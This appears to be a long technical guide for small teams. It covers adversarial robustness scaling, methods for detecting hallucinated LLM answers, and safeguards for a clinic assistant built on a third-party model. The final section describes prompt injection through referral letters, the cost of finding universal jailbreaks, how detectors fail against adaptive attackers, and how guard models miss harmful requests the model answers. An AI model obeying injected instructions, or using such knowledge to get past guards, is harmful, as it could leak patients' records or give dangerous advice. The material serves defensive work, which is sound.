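In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States raised the record for CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 71.1% to 73.7%, with 93.7% clean accuracy. Single-step training on a gaming card gets about 46% under attack, so the gap between an expensive defence and a very cheap one is at least 27 points, far more than the differences among the cheap methods.

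The record network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million image samples, nearly all of them synthetic. By the paper's formula, training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That would take one H100, a high-end data-centre processor, about 40 days at the speed the paper assumes, and longer in practice. A well-equipped university group could manage that, but the team also did hundreds of other training runs to find good settings, and its experiments used more than 10²² operations in total.

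Others can now use what those runs revealed. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the error *L* (a mix of clean and attacked error) from the number of weights *N* and the number of training images *D*:

*L* = *A*/*N*^0.24 + *B*/*D*^0.23 + *E*.

Using ten times as many weights shrinks the first term by about 42%, and using ten times as many images shrinks the second by about 41%. The previous record-holder used too large a network and too few images. With the same compute, a network less than a third of the size was about one point more robust. Training a network half the best size for a given compute budget takes only about 10% more compute, which is worthwhile for a team that will run the network on modest hardware.

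More compute cannot reduce the error below *E*, which is 0.48 for perfect synthetic images. The paper converts the error, *L*, to robust accuracy with the formula 1.2575 − 0.7496*L*, which gives a ceiling of about 90%. With one of the best image generators the team used, *E* is 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%. Getting close to 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record run used.

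Part of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark itself. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their network, and the team judged that 727 no longer showed the labelled object clearly. Some looked like a different animal. Excluding all 727 raises the network's score to 79.5%. Three people are a small sample, but the result suggests that a limit of 8/255 on such tiny images sometimes lets the attacker change what the image shows.

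More recent work gives other reasons to doubt that robustness depends on size alone. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by only 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute at prediction time can also help if training has prepared the model to use it.

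For text classifiers, the compute needed for defence grows more slowly than the compute needed to train the model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) applied adversarial training to spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open-weight language models. The compute needed to bring a strong attack's success rate below 10% grew with model size *N* as *N*^0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. This was about 0.3% of the compute used for the model's original training for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. A team that downloads such a model needs compute only for the defence. But it can't save compute by training against a weaker attack, because no model of any size reached the target that way. This is a single case study, and the 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78.

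A small team that wants the best results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet should download a ready-made robust network. RobustBench gives access to more than 80 through its "Model Zoo" and software library. Few practitioners need to sort images into those datasets' classes, though, so most would have to retrain a downloaded network on their own images. Ordinary retraining does not train the network to stay robust, so the team should use adversarial training at this stage too and test the result with AutoAttack. Some of the protection may still not carry over. Zimmerli and colleagues found that adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks generalised better across changes in structure but not across changes in colour.

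## Detecting unreliable answers from a language model

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of answers, and its probabilities show how uncertain it is between them. A language model can word the same answer in countless ways, so the same calculation mixes uncertainty about the wording with uncertainty about the answer. It can also write a fluent sentence that is false, which researchers call a hallucination. Most practitioners didn't train the model they use, and many can't inspect its internals, so a useful check has to work with little access to the model.

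### Why word probabilities mislead

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. This probability mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording.

The entropy over a model's sentences can be high even when they all give the same answer. Suppose a model names the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", each a third of the time. The entropy is 1.10 nats, the maximum for three options. A model that says "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin" a third of the time each has the same entropy. Sentence length also distorts the entropy, because every extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below 1. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probability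 over the tokens, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification.

Some providers also hide the probabilities, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 when Gal and colleagues ran their tests. A user who sees only the text can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence. The user can also calculate the answer's probability with a separate open-weight model, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the first's.

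### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it as follows:

1. Ask the question once at a low temperature (0.1), which makes the likeliest tokens even likelier, and keep the result as the model's answer.
2. Ask the same question ten more times at a temperature of 1, so that the answers can vary.
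3. Group the answers by meaning. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group. If each of the two entails the other, given the question, put the answer in that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the provider hides the probabilities, use each group's share of the ten answers instead.
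5. Calculate the entropy over the groups, where *P*(*c*) is the probability or share of group *c*:

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

A second language model does the comparisons in step 3. The team used GPT-3.5 for sentences. For very short answers, they used DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

One of the paper's examples asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If seven of ten answers named the first, two the second and one something else, the semantic entropy would be

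0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.80 nats.

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers fell into one group, whether they were right or wrong, and 2.30 if all ten differed.

The result depends on how finely the comparison model separates meanings. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The same separation might be right for a question about a legal deadline.

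### How well it worked in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. AUC here measures how well the uncertainty scores separate wrong answers from correct ones.

Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy over sentences. P(True), in which the model is shown several of its own answers and asked whether the main one is true, reached 69.8%. A classifier trained on the model's internal states and on labelled examples reached 68.7%, and did worse on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, and the version without probabilities did about as well as the full one.

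These models are now several generations old. Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) have since tested the method on questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology. It identified uncertain answers better than perplexity, a measure calculated from token probabilities, according to the publication list of OATML, Gal's research group at Oxford.

Long answers need a more complex method. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may cover the person's family and the other her career, so comparing them sentence by sentence reveals little about whether the facts are right. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split each biography into separate claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. They put every question to the original model three times, calculated the semantic entropy of the three answers and the claim together, and averaged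 the entropy over the six questions.

This method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, in a test on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from 21 biographies written by GPT-4. But it takes a lot of computation, because each claim requires 18 new answers, or 126 for a biography with seven claims. The weakest step was writing the questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and one kind of text.

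### Reducing the cost of sampling

Ten extra answers per question is too many for some applications. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with Bayesian statistics, which achieves the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, or about six instead of ten.

A probe removes the sampling altogether once it has been trained. It is a simple classifier that reads a language model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained theirs in four steps:

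1. Run the model on a set of questions and save one layer's hidden state for each.
2. Sample ten answers to every question and calculate the semantic entropy *H*.
3. Split the questions into low and high entropy at the value of γ that minimises

   Σ_low (*H* − mean of low group)² + Σ_high (*H* − mean of high group)².

4. Train a logistic regression to predict from the hidden state which group a question belongs to.

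The labels come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to grade answers. The probe then takes one run for each new question, and it can work even before the model writes its first word.

The usual alternative to a semantic entropy probe is a probe trained on graded answers to predict whether the model is right. The two kinds of probe performed about equally on types of question that were in the training data. On other types, the semantic entropy probes had an AUC 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues also checked that the semantic entropy probe responds to uncertainty. When they added a passage containing the answer to each question, one model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too.

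Probes were still less accurate than sampling ten answers. They also require access to the model's hidden states, which in practice means an open-weight model, so a team that rents a closed model can't use them. A team that runs its own model and handles many questions could reasonably accept the loss of accuracy.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Users can also ask any model for a confidence score along with its answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this adds little computation but that the scores are systematically too high.

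Stated confidence is much less reliable in some models than in others. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 ways to estimate a model's uncertainty from its text alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B was right 26% of the time. Its stated confidence was off by 64 points on average, which implies that it typically claimed about 90%. GPT-5-mini was right 62% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 12 points.

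A better prompt asks the model for several candidate answers, plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. This makes the model spread its confidence over the alternatives. On the same questions, this prompt cut Qwen3-4B's average gap from 64 points to 20.

The next table compares this candidate list with semantic entropy. The figures are AUCs from Wang and Zhang's results, averaged over three sets of open-ended questions.

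| Model | Semantic entropy, five samples | Candidate list, asked once | Candidate list, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 76.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.9% | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.9% | 75.4% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.7% | 81.7% | 80.9% |

Averaged over all four models, a single candidate list scores slightly better than semantic entropy (77.1% against 76.1%), but only because of GPT-5-mini. For the other three, semantic entropy is as good or better, but a team that can generate five samples does better still by asking for a candidate list each time and averaging the confidence for each distinct answer.

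Sampling did not help GPT-5-mini on average, mainly because of a drop on one dataset, CoQA. The model got only about 28 of 500 questions wrong there, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Hybrid methods, which combine a model's stated confidence with how well its sampled answers agree, did best overall on open-ended questions. One of the strongest, DiNCo, checks whether the model is also confident in answers that contradict its own. If the model gives 90% to one birthplace and 80% to another, DiNCo divides 0.9 by 1.7 and gets 53%. It then averages this with an agreement score.

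### Reasoning models

Reasoning models generate a long chain of working before each answer, so every extra sample takes a lot of compute. The working may also include several answers that the model rejects before giving its final one, so the final answers could agree more often than the model's reliability justifies.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. Their hybrid score is

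confidence = ½ × (share of samples that give the commonest answer) + ½ × (average stated confidence of those samples).

If two samples both choose B, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If they disagree, the method picks one answer at random. If that answer has a stated confidence of 90%, it scores ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70.

| Subject | Stated confidence, one sample | Stated confidence, eight samples | Agreement, eight samples | Both, two samples |
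|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3% | 81.4% | 79.4% | 84.2% |
| Other sciences | 73.8% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 80.2% |
| Humanities | 68.5% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 74.9% |

Combining agreement between samples with the model's stated confidence gave a higher AUC with two samples than either signal alone gave with eight. Two samples either agree or disagree, so agreement only sorts questions into two groups, and stated confidence ranks the questions within each group. Changing the weights made almost no difference as long as both signals counted. A plain request for a confidence score also worked about as well as more elaborate instructions, so a team has little to tune.

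The results were much weaker in some subjects. On law questions, stated confidence had an AUC of 57.4%, and even the combined score with eight samples reached only 68.1%. A method that works on mathematics may therefore not work on a law firm's questions.

### Errors that a model repeats

All these methods can fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed can change them. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training data, it may repeat the error in all ten samples, in which case the entropy will be zero.

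Confident errors are common. *HACK* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong even though they had learned the right answer. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of wrong answers with both high probability and low semantic entropy.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested detection on the hardest cases, where the model gave its answer a probability of at least 95%. Agreement among ten samples was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 53.5% for a Mistral model and 51.6% for a Qwen model. More than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through all ten samples. The entropy of the model's token probabilities did better (68.6% and 73.2%), so probabilities are still worth using where a provider reveals them, but low entropy is weak evidence that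 an answer is true. These results are consistent with the much higher AUCs in the other tests, which included many questions on which the model was less certain.

Semantic entropy takes all its samples from one setting of the model's weights, so it can't measure epistemic uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore classes it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. More samples from the same model can't reveal that its weights encode a false belief.

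A second model can help detect an unreliable answer if it doesn't share the first model's error. Wang and Zhang describe research in which comparing a model's answer with another model's improved the uncertainty estimate, even when the second model was weaker. But two models trained on much the same web pages may share a misconception. Checking the answer against a trusted document avoids relying on either model's uncertainty, though it takes more time and money.

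### Languages other than English

Models make more factual errors in languages with less training data. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) compared five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The smallest model did worst in Icelandic, where up to 60% of its answers contained at least one hallucination.

Hallucination detectors seem to lose less performance in low-resource languages than the models they check. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested three detectors on four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy often fell several times as much as the detectors' performance. But a detector that catches 80% of errors misses 20 if the model makes 100 and 80 if it makes 400, so more errors still go undetected when accuracy falls.

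Detectors that read a model's internal states beat those that sample its answers, but did poorly when trained only on English examples. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) also used internal states and found that detection was nearly as good in French as in English. Detection was weakest in Amharic, which is rare in the training data of the older models it tested.

Sampling needs no training examples in the target language. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a public competition, used entropy over sampled answers to mark the false parts of a text. It ranked highly in Basque, Italian and Hindi, but it also flagged some correct text.

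The software that compares meanings also has to handle the language. Datta and colleagues grouped answers with a multilingual model that converts sentences to numbers and measures how close those numbers are. In Wang and Zhang's English tests, such methods generally did worse than entailment checks, probably because two sentences can be very similar but give different dates.

### Choosing a method and a cut-off

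The AUCs in this table come from different models and questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Access needed | Answers generated per question | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Text only | 6 to 11 | 79% (Farquhar), 76% (Wang) |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | 1, after training | Below semantic entropy (Kossen) |
| Stated confidence, once | Text only | 1 | 70–77% (Wang), 69–74% (Del) |
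| Stated confidence, five samples | Text only | 5 | 79–83% (Wang) |
| Stated confidence and agreement, two samples | Text only | 2 | 75–84% (Del) |

A small team should probably start by sampling two answers and combining the model's stated confidence with whether the answers agree. This works with closed models, needs no training and costs about twice as much as a single answer. The main evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where agreement is very easy to check. For free text, the team also needs an entailment check to tell whether answers agree, and five samples are worth trying if the budget allows.

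The team then has to decide when the model should abstain, meaning that the application withholds the answer or passes the question to a person. A variant of conformal prediction sets the cut-off:

1. Collect *n* typical questions from the application's users and have someone qualified grade the model's answers.
2. Calculate the confidence score for each answer.
3. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of questions that receive a wrong answer.
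4. Find the lowest cut-off at which (wrong answers at or above the cut-off + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than α.
5. Show only answers that score at or above it.

With 199 questions and α = 5%, the cut-off may let through at most nine wrong answers. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next answer being wrong too, making at most ten wrong answers among 200 questions. If the new question is exchangeable with the others, its chance of receiving a wrong answer is therefore at most 5% on average.

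The guarantee covers all questions, including those on which the model abstains. If the model answers 120 of the 199 and gets nine wrong, 7.5% of the answers that users see are wrong. A team that cares about the error rate among displayed answers should measure it on a fresh set of graded questions. The set needs to be fairly large, because three errors in 100 displayed answers are still compatible with a true error rate of about 7%.

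Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions for tuning, which is enough to compare methods but makes the cut-off very cautious. At α = 5%, the rule would allow only one wrong answer among the 50, so the application would probably withhold many correct answers.

Grading local questions also shows how often the model is confidently wrong. If more than nine of the 199 answers are wrong and share the highest confidence score, the team can meet the 5% target only by withholding every answer. It then needs a better model or a source of facts to check against. The team should set a separate cut-off for each language and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, since a given score may no longer mean the same thing.

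## Guarding an application built on someone else's language model

Suppose a charity runs a clinic and builds an assistant on a language model that a company trained. The assistant reads referral letters and patients' emails, answers questions and can send messages. It may get facts wrong, and the methods for detecting unreliable answers help with that. It may also give a patient dangerous advice, help a user do harm, or send someone's records to a stranger because a letter contains an instruction to do so. The charity can't retrain the model, so it depends on the safeguards the provider built in and those the charity adds around the model.

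### Hosted or open-weight model

If the clinic uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, it also gets the provider's safeguards. These usually include training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs.

The strength of these safeguards varies widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the Berkeley non-profit research group FAR.AI, describes tests of four leading models. The group estimated what an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable way around the safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, and under $300 for one of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The group found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the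 toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

The test only covered help with weapons of mass harm and cyberattacks, which few of the clinic's users will ask for. Safeguards can be much weaker against everyday misuse. *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested whether models would falsify medical notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 66% of the requests, and Gemini 2.5 refused none of 2,100. A clinic that worries about forged sick notes can't assume its provider's safeguards will block them.

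Good results in normal use also don't guarantee good results under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, but every model tested did worse when prompts were written to get around its safeguards. When MLCommons itself tested 39 models, no model's score under attack matched its ordinary safety rating.

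An open-weight model can run on the clinic's own computers, so patients' text never leaves the building. The only safeguard that comes with the model is its training to refuse, which anyone who can modify the weights can remove, so the clinic has to add its own filters. Having to do this is less of a disadvantage than it used to be. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card detected harmful English posts about as well as leading proprietary models.

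A small team without security staff is probably better off with a well-defended hosted model if the law and its contract let it send patient data to the provider. If they don't, an open-weight model with a separate filter is a reasonable alternative. Either way, the provider doesn't know which patient a message is for or who may see which record, so the clinic has to enforce those rules itself.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

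A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Anyone who sends the clinic a letter can therefore include instructions to the assistant in it. Researchers call this prompt injection. The sender needs no access to the clinic's systems, and the staff member who asked for a summary of the letter may never notice the injection.

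Telling the model to ignore such instructions is not enough. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents, which are models that can use tools or pass messages to one another. The agents had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests, but attacks got four of them to act outside their role.

Screening the text helps more. In the same study, cleaning text at every boundary between agents cut the success rate of indirect injection from 43% to 9.5%. Specialised detectors also score well on public datasets. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who are not vendors of any of the systems tested, compared 33 screening systems from 17 developers. In their comparison, the free detector PIGuard caught 92% of injection attempts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts.

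However, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 92% chance of detection, at least one of ten attempts would get through 57% of the time. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) warns that, like defences for image classifiers, detectors that do well on fixed datasets can fail against adaptive attacks. *APEX* (2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is that screening assumes malicious text looks different from ordinary text. That assumption fails when an instruction is worded like a normal part of a referral letter.

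Limiting permissions avoids the need to recognise the attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. One way to achieve this is privilege separation, which gives the reading and the acting to different models. In the clinic it could work like this:

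1. A model with no tools reads the letter and fills in a form with the type of appointment, the urgency and a date. Each field accepts only a date or a value from a fixed list.
2. An ordinary program checks the form and discards anything that doesn't fit.
3. A second model sees the form and the staff member's request, but never the letter, and chooses an action.
4. The program takes the recipient's address from the patient's record, so neither model can change it.

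A malicious letter could still put the wrong urgency or date on the form, but it could not send records to a new address, because no text in the letter reaches the part of the system that chooses addresses. A programmer can also confirm with an ordinary software test that the sending function rejects every address outside the patient's record, whereas a detector's success rate can only be estimated from past attacks.

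Limiting permissions makes the assistant less useful. If a letter asks the clinic to copy in a social worker, a member of staff has to do it. The model that reads the letters can still write a free-text summary for staff, as long as no tool acts on it. A malicious letter could make that summary misleading. For an assistant that handles medical records, the added safety seems worth the lost convenience. Limiting permissions takes some programming skill but hardly any compute, so it suits a small team better than most defences.

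### How a guard model works

Permissions control what the assistant does, but they don't stop it from giving a patient dangerous advice. For that, the clinic can use a guard model, a separate classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of the assistant. The guard model has three parts.

A guard's policy lists what counts as harmful. Policies differ, which is one reason guards give different results. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), the fourteen categories in Meta's Llama Guard come from Meta's usage policy and put heavy weight on privacy and intellectual property. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a category for politically sensitive topics, so it might flag patients at a refugee clinic who describe why they fled.

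The classification step is usually done by a small language model trained to read a text and write a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Its probabilities for the two labels give a score:

*s* = *p*(unsafe) / [*p*(safe) + *p*(unsafe)].

The application flags the text if its score *s* is at least the threshold *t*. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Qwen3Guard offers a simple version of this choice through a middle label, "controversial", which counts as harmful in strict mode but not in loose mode. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival guard, tested both modes of the 8-billion-parameter version on prompts in many languages. Switching from loose to strict raised the share of harmful prompts it caught from 75% to 87% and lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 95% to 89%.

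OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets developers write their own policy, which it reasons through before answering. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, fast-changing risks and teams with too few examples to train a classifier, if speed is not critical. This could suit a clinic, where ordinary conversations about overdoses, sex and self-injury resemble the content that general guards are trained to block. The clinic's policy could allow questions about a prescribed dose and send any sign of suicidal intent straight to a nurse. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that the model comes without a default policy, so someone has to write and test one.

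A guard with the wrong policy can do harm in a clinic even if it catches nearly everything it should. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) and Google's ShieldGemma (2 billion) both blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. Both guards stopped queries before the main model could explain its refusal, so a patient in distress might get a standard error message instead of advice on where to find help.

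### Comparing the open-weight guards

Developers' own figures tend to overstate how well their guards work, so the table uses two outside comparisons. Waibl and colleagues tested guards on 1,100 clearly harmful and 300 clearly harmless requests. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, some of them disguised to get past safeguards. Their F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught.

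| Guard | Parameters | Harmful requests caught (Waibl) | F1, English (Wu) | F1, Chinese (Wu) | Running cost (Waibl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 94.9% | 87.3% | 92.3% | $0.13 per 1,000 requests |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 92.7% | 84.2% | 89.7% | $0.13 per 1,000 requests |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 92–93% | 90.6% | 93.2% | $0.12 per 1,000 requests |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 89% | 86.1% | 89.9% | Hosted: $0.07 per million tokens read, $0.30 written |
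| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 70.4% | 69.1% | 57.4% | Hosted: $0.20 per million tokens |

Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard did best in both studies. Size is a poor guide to performance, since the smallest Qwen3Guard beat Llama Guard 4, which is twenty times as large. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which used 79,331 samples, also found that larger guards were no better at detecting harm. In its tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked first, catching 84% of unsafe content, while Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard missed up to 75%. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard conflicts with the table, probably because each team had to write its own policy for that model.

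A guard's setup can matter even more than that. ShieldGemma, which blocked nearly all the harmful medical queries, caught only about 18% of Waibl and colleagues' harmful requests, averaged across categories. A difference in difficulty can't plausibly explain such a large gap, so the policies or settings probably differed. A clinic should test a guard on its own cases, with the exact settings it will use, before trusting any published figure.

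For a clinic, a guard model's performance in some categories matters more than its average score. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen3Guard caught 91% of requests about self-harm and 93% of those that violated privacy, while Llama Guard 4 caught 64% and 69%. With only 100 requests per category, each figure could be off by several points, but not by enough to change which model did better.

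A clinic loses almost no accuracy on this task by using a free guard instead of a leading general model. When checking answers rather than requests, Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of the harmful ones at $0.09 per 1,000, and GPT-5.2 caught 95.4% at $0.95. The difference in detection is well within the margin of error. General models are better at detecting jailbreaks. Every specialised detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, while GPT-5.2 flagged 16%.

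The costs per request hold only if the graphics processor is never idle. Waibl and colleagues rented an H100 for $2.39 an hour, or about $1,700 a month however few requests arrive. A clinic with little traffic would do better to run a small guard on a computer it already owns. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to its model card as reported by TechInformed, and the smallest Qwen3Guard needs far less memory. If patient data may leave the clinic, the clinic can also pay per request for a general open-weight model. The hosted gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless ones, for 64 cents per 10,000 requests. It took 0.7 seconds per request, and Qwen3Guard took 0.2.

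Claims about language support need the most caution. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists 119 languages and dialects, PolyGuard's developers list 17, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a newer guard that was trained on 12 and also handles images. But a guard may not work well in every language it supports. *BabelSafe* (2026) found that the scores of several multilingual guards, including PolyGuard, fall steeply in some languages. The Polish developers of *Bielik Guard* (2026) report that multilingual guards wrongly flag about one in six Polish prompts. They have a competing product, but the clinic can easily check the claim with a few hundred messages in its patients' languages.

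The Nemotron developers also mention that their guard's false alarms are concentrated on images of documents, which can look like private information. That matters for this assistant because a clinic's referral letters do contain private information, so a guard that flags it would flag nearly every letter.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 9 of the 10, along with about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. If the clinic blocks everything the guard flags, it blocks about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one.

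In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those the guard catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*].

The share of flags that are correct here is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the guard could wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of harmless requests.

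This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so much harmful text. In Wu and colleagues' test, 57% of the prompts were unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the effect. Its developers tested their guard on 29,053 answers in 17 languages, of which 16.6% were unsafe. The guard made 1,482 false alarms and missed 360 unsafe answers. It caught about 93% of the unsafe answers and flagged 6% of the safe ones, and three quarters of its flags were correct. If only one answer in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 1.5% of its flags would be correct.

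The published false-alarm rates also vary so much that the 1% in the example may be optimistic. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged none of Waibl and colleagues' 300 harmless requests, but those requests were chosen to be clearly harmless, and a guard with a true rate of 1% would also flag none of them about one time in twenty. On more varied material, *Exstill* (2026), written by the developers of a rival guard, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless content. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its own guard stopped about 4 to 5% of harmless queries in real traffic, and that Qwen3Guard stopped more. To show that its rate was below 0.1%, a clinic would need about 3,000 harmless requests in a row without a false alarm.

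A small application can have a person review the flags. At 200 requests a day, the clinic would take 50 days to receive 10,000 requests, so the 109 flags would come to about two a day. Even a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce only ten false alarms a day. Large platforms can't have people review all their flags. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that automated detection on social media either removed many harmless posts or missed much of the hate speech, though it ranked posts well enough to help human reviewers decide which to check first. In a simulation with realistic numbers of reviewers, moderation reduced exposure to hate speech by only 24.5%.

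The clinic should not assume that a guard that catches 90% of harmful requests overall will catch 90% of those the model answers, because the guard often misses the same harmful requests as the model. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged 63% of the requests in one test set that the model had refused and only 27% of those it had answered. If the clinic's model answers 10% of harmful requests and the guard catches 27% of those, about 7% of harmful requests get past both, compared with 1% if the guard caught 90%. The gap was much smaller for gpt-oss-safeguard (66% and 65%), an advantage that overall detection rates don't show.

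Screening the assistant's answers as well as the requests catches some harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. For outgoing messages, a simple rule may be more useful than a guard model. A program can compare each message with the clinic's database and hold it if it contains another patient's name or record number.

### Human approval and logging

If staff had to approve everything the assistant does, they would lose most of the time it saves them. People who approve hundreds of similar messages a day also tend to stop reading them. The assistant can sensibly send fixed reminders on its own, with the date and address taken from the patient's record, while any message with free text or medical content requires staff approval. Approval matters most for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message.

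The person who approves a message should see the full text, the recipient and the document that prompted it. If she sees only the assistant's summary, a malicious letter that misled the assistant may mislead her as well.

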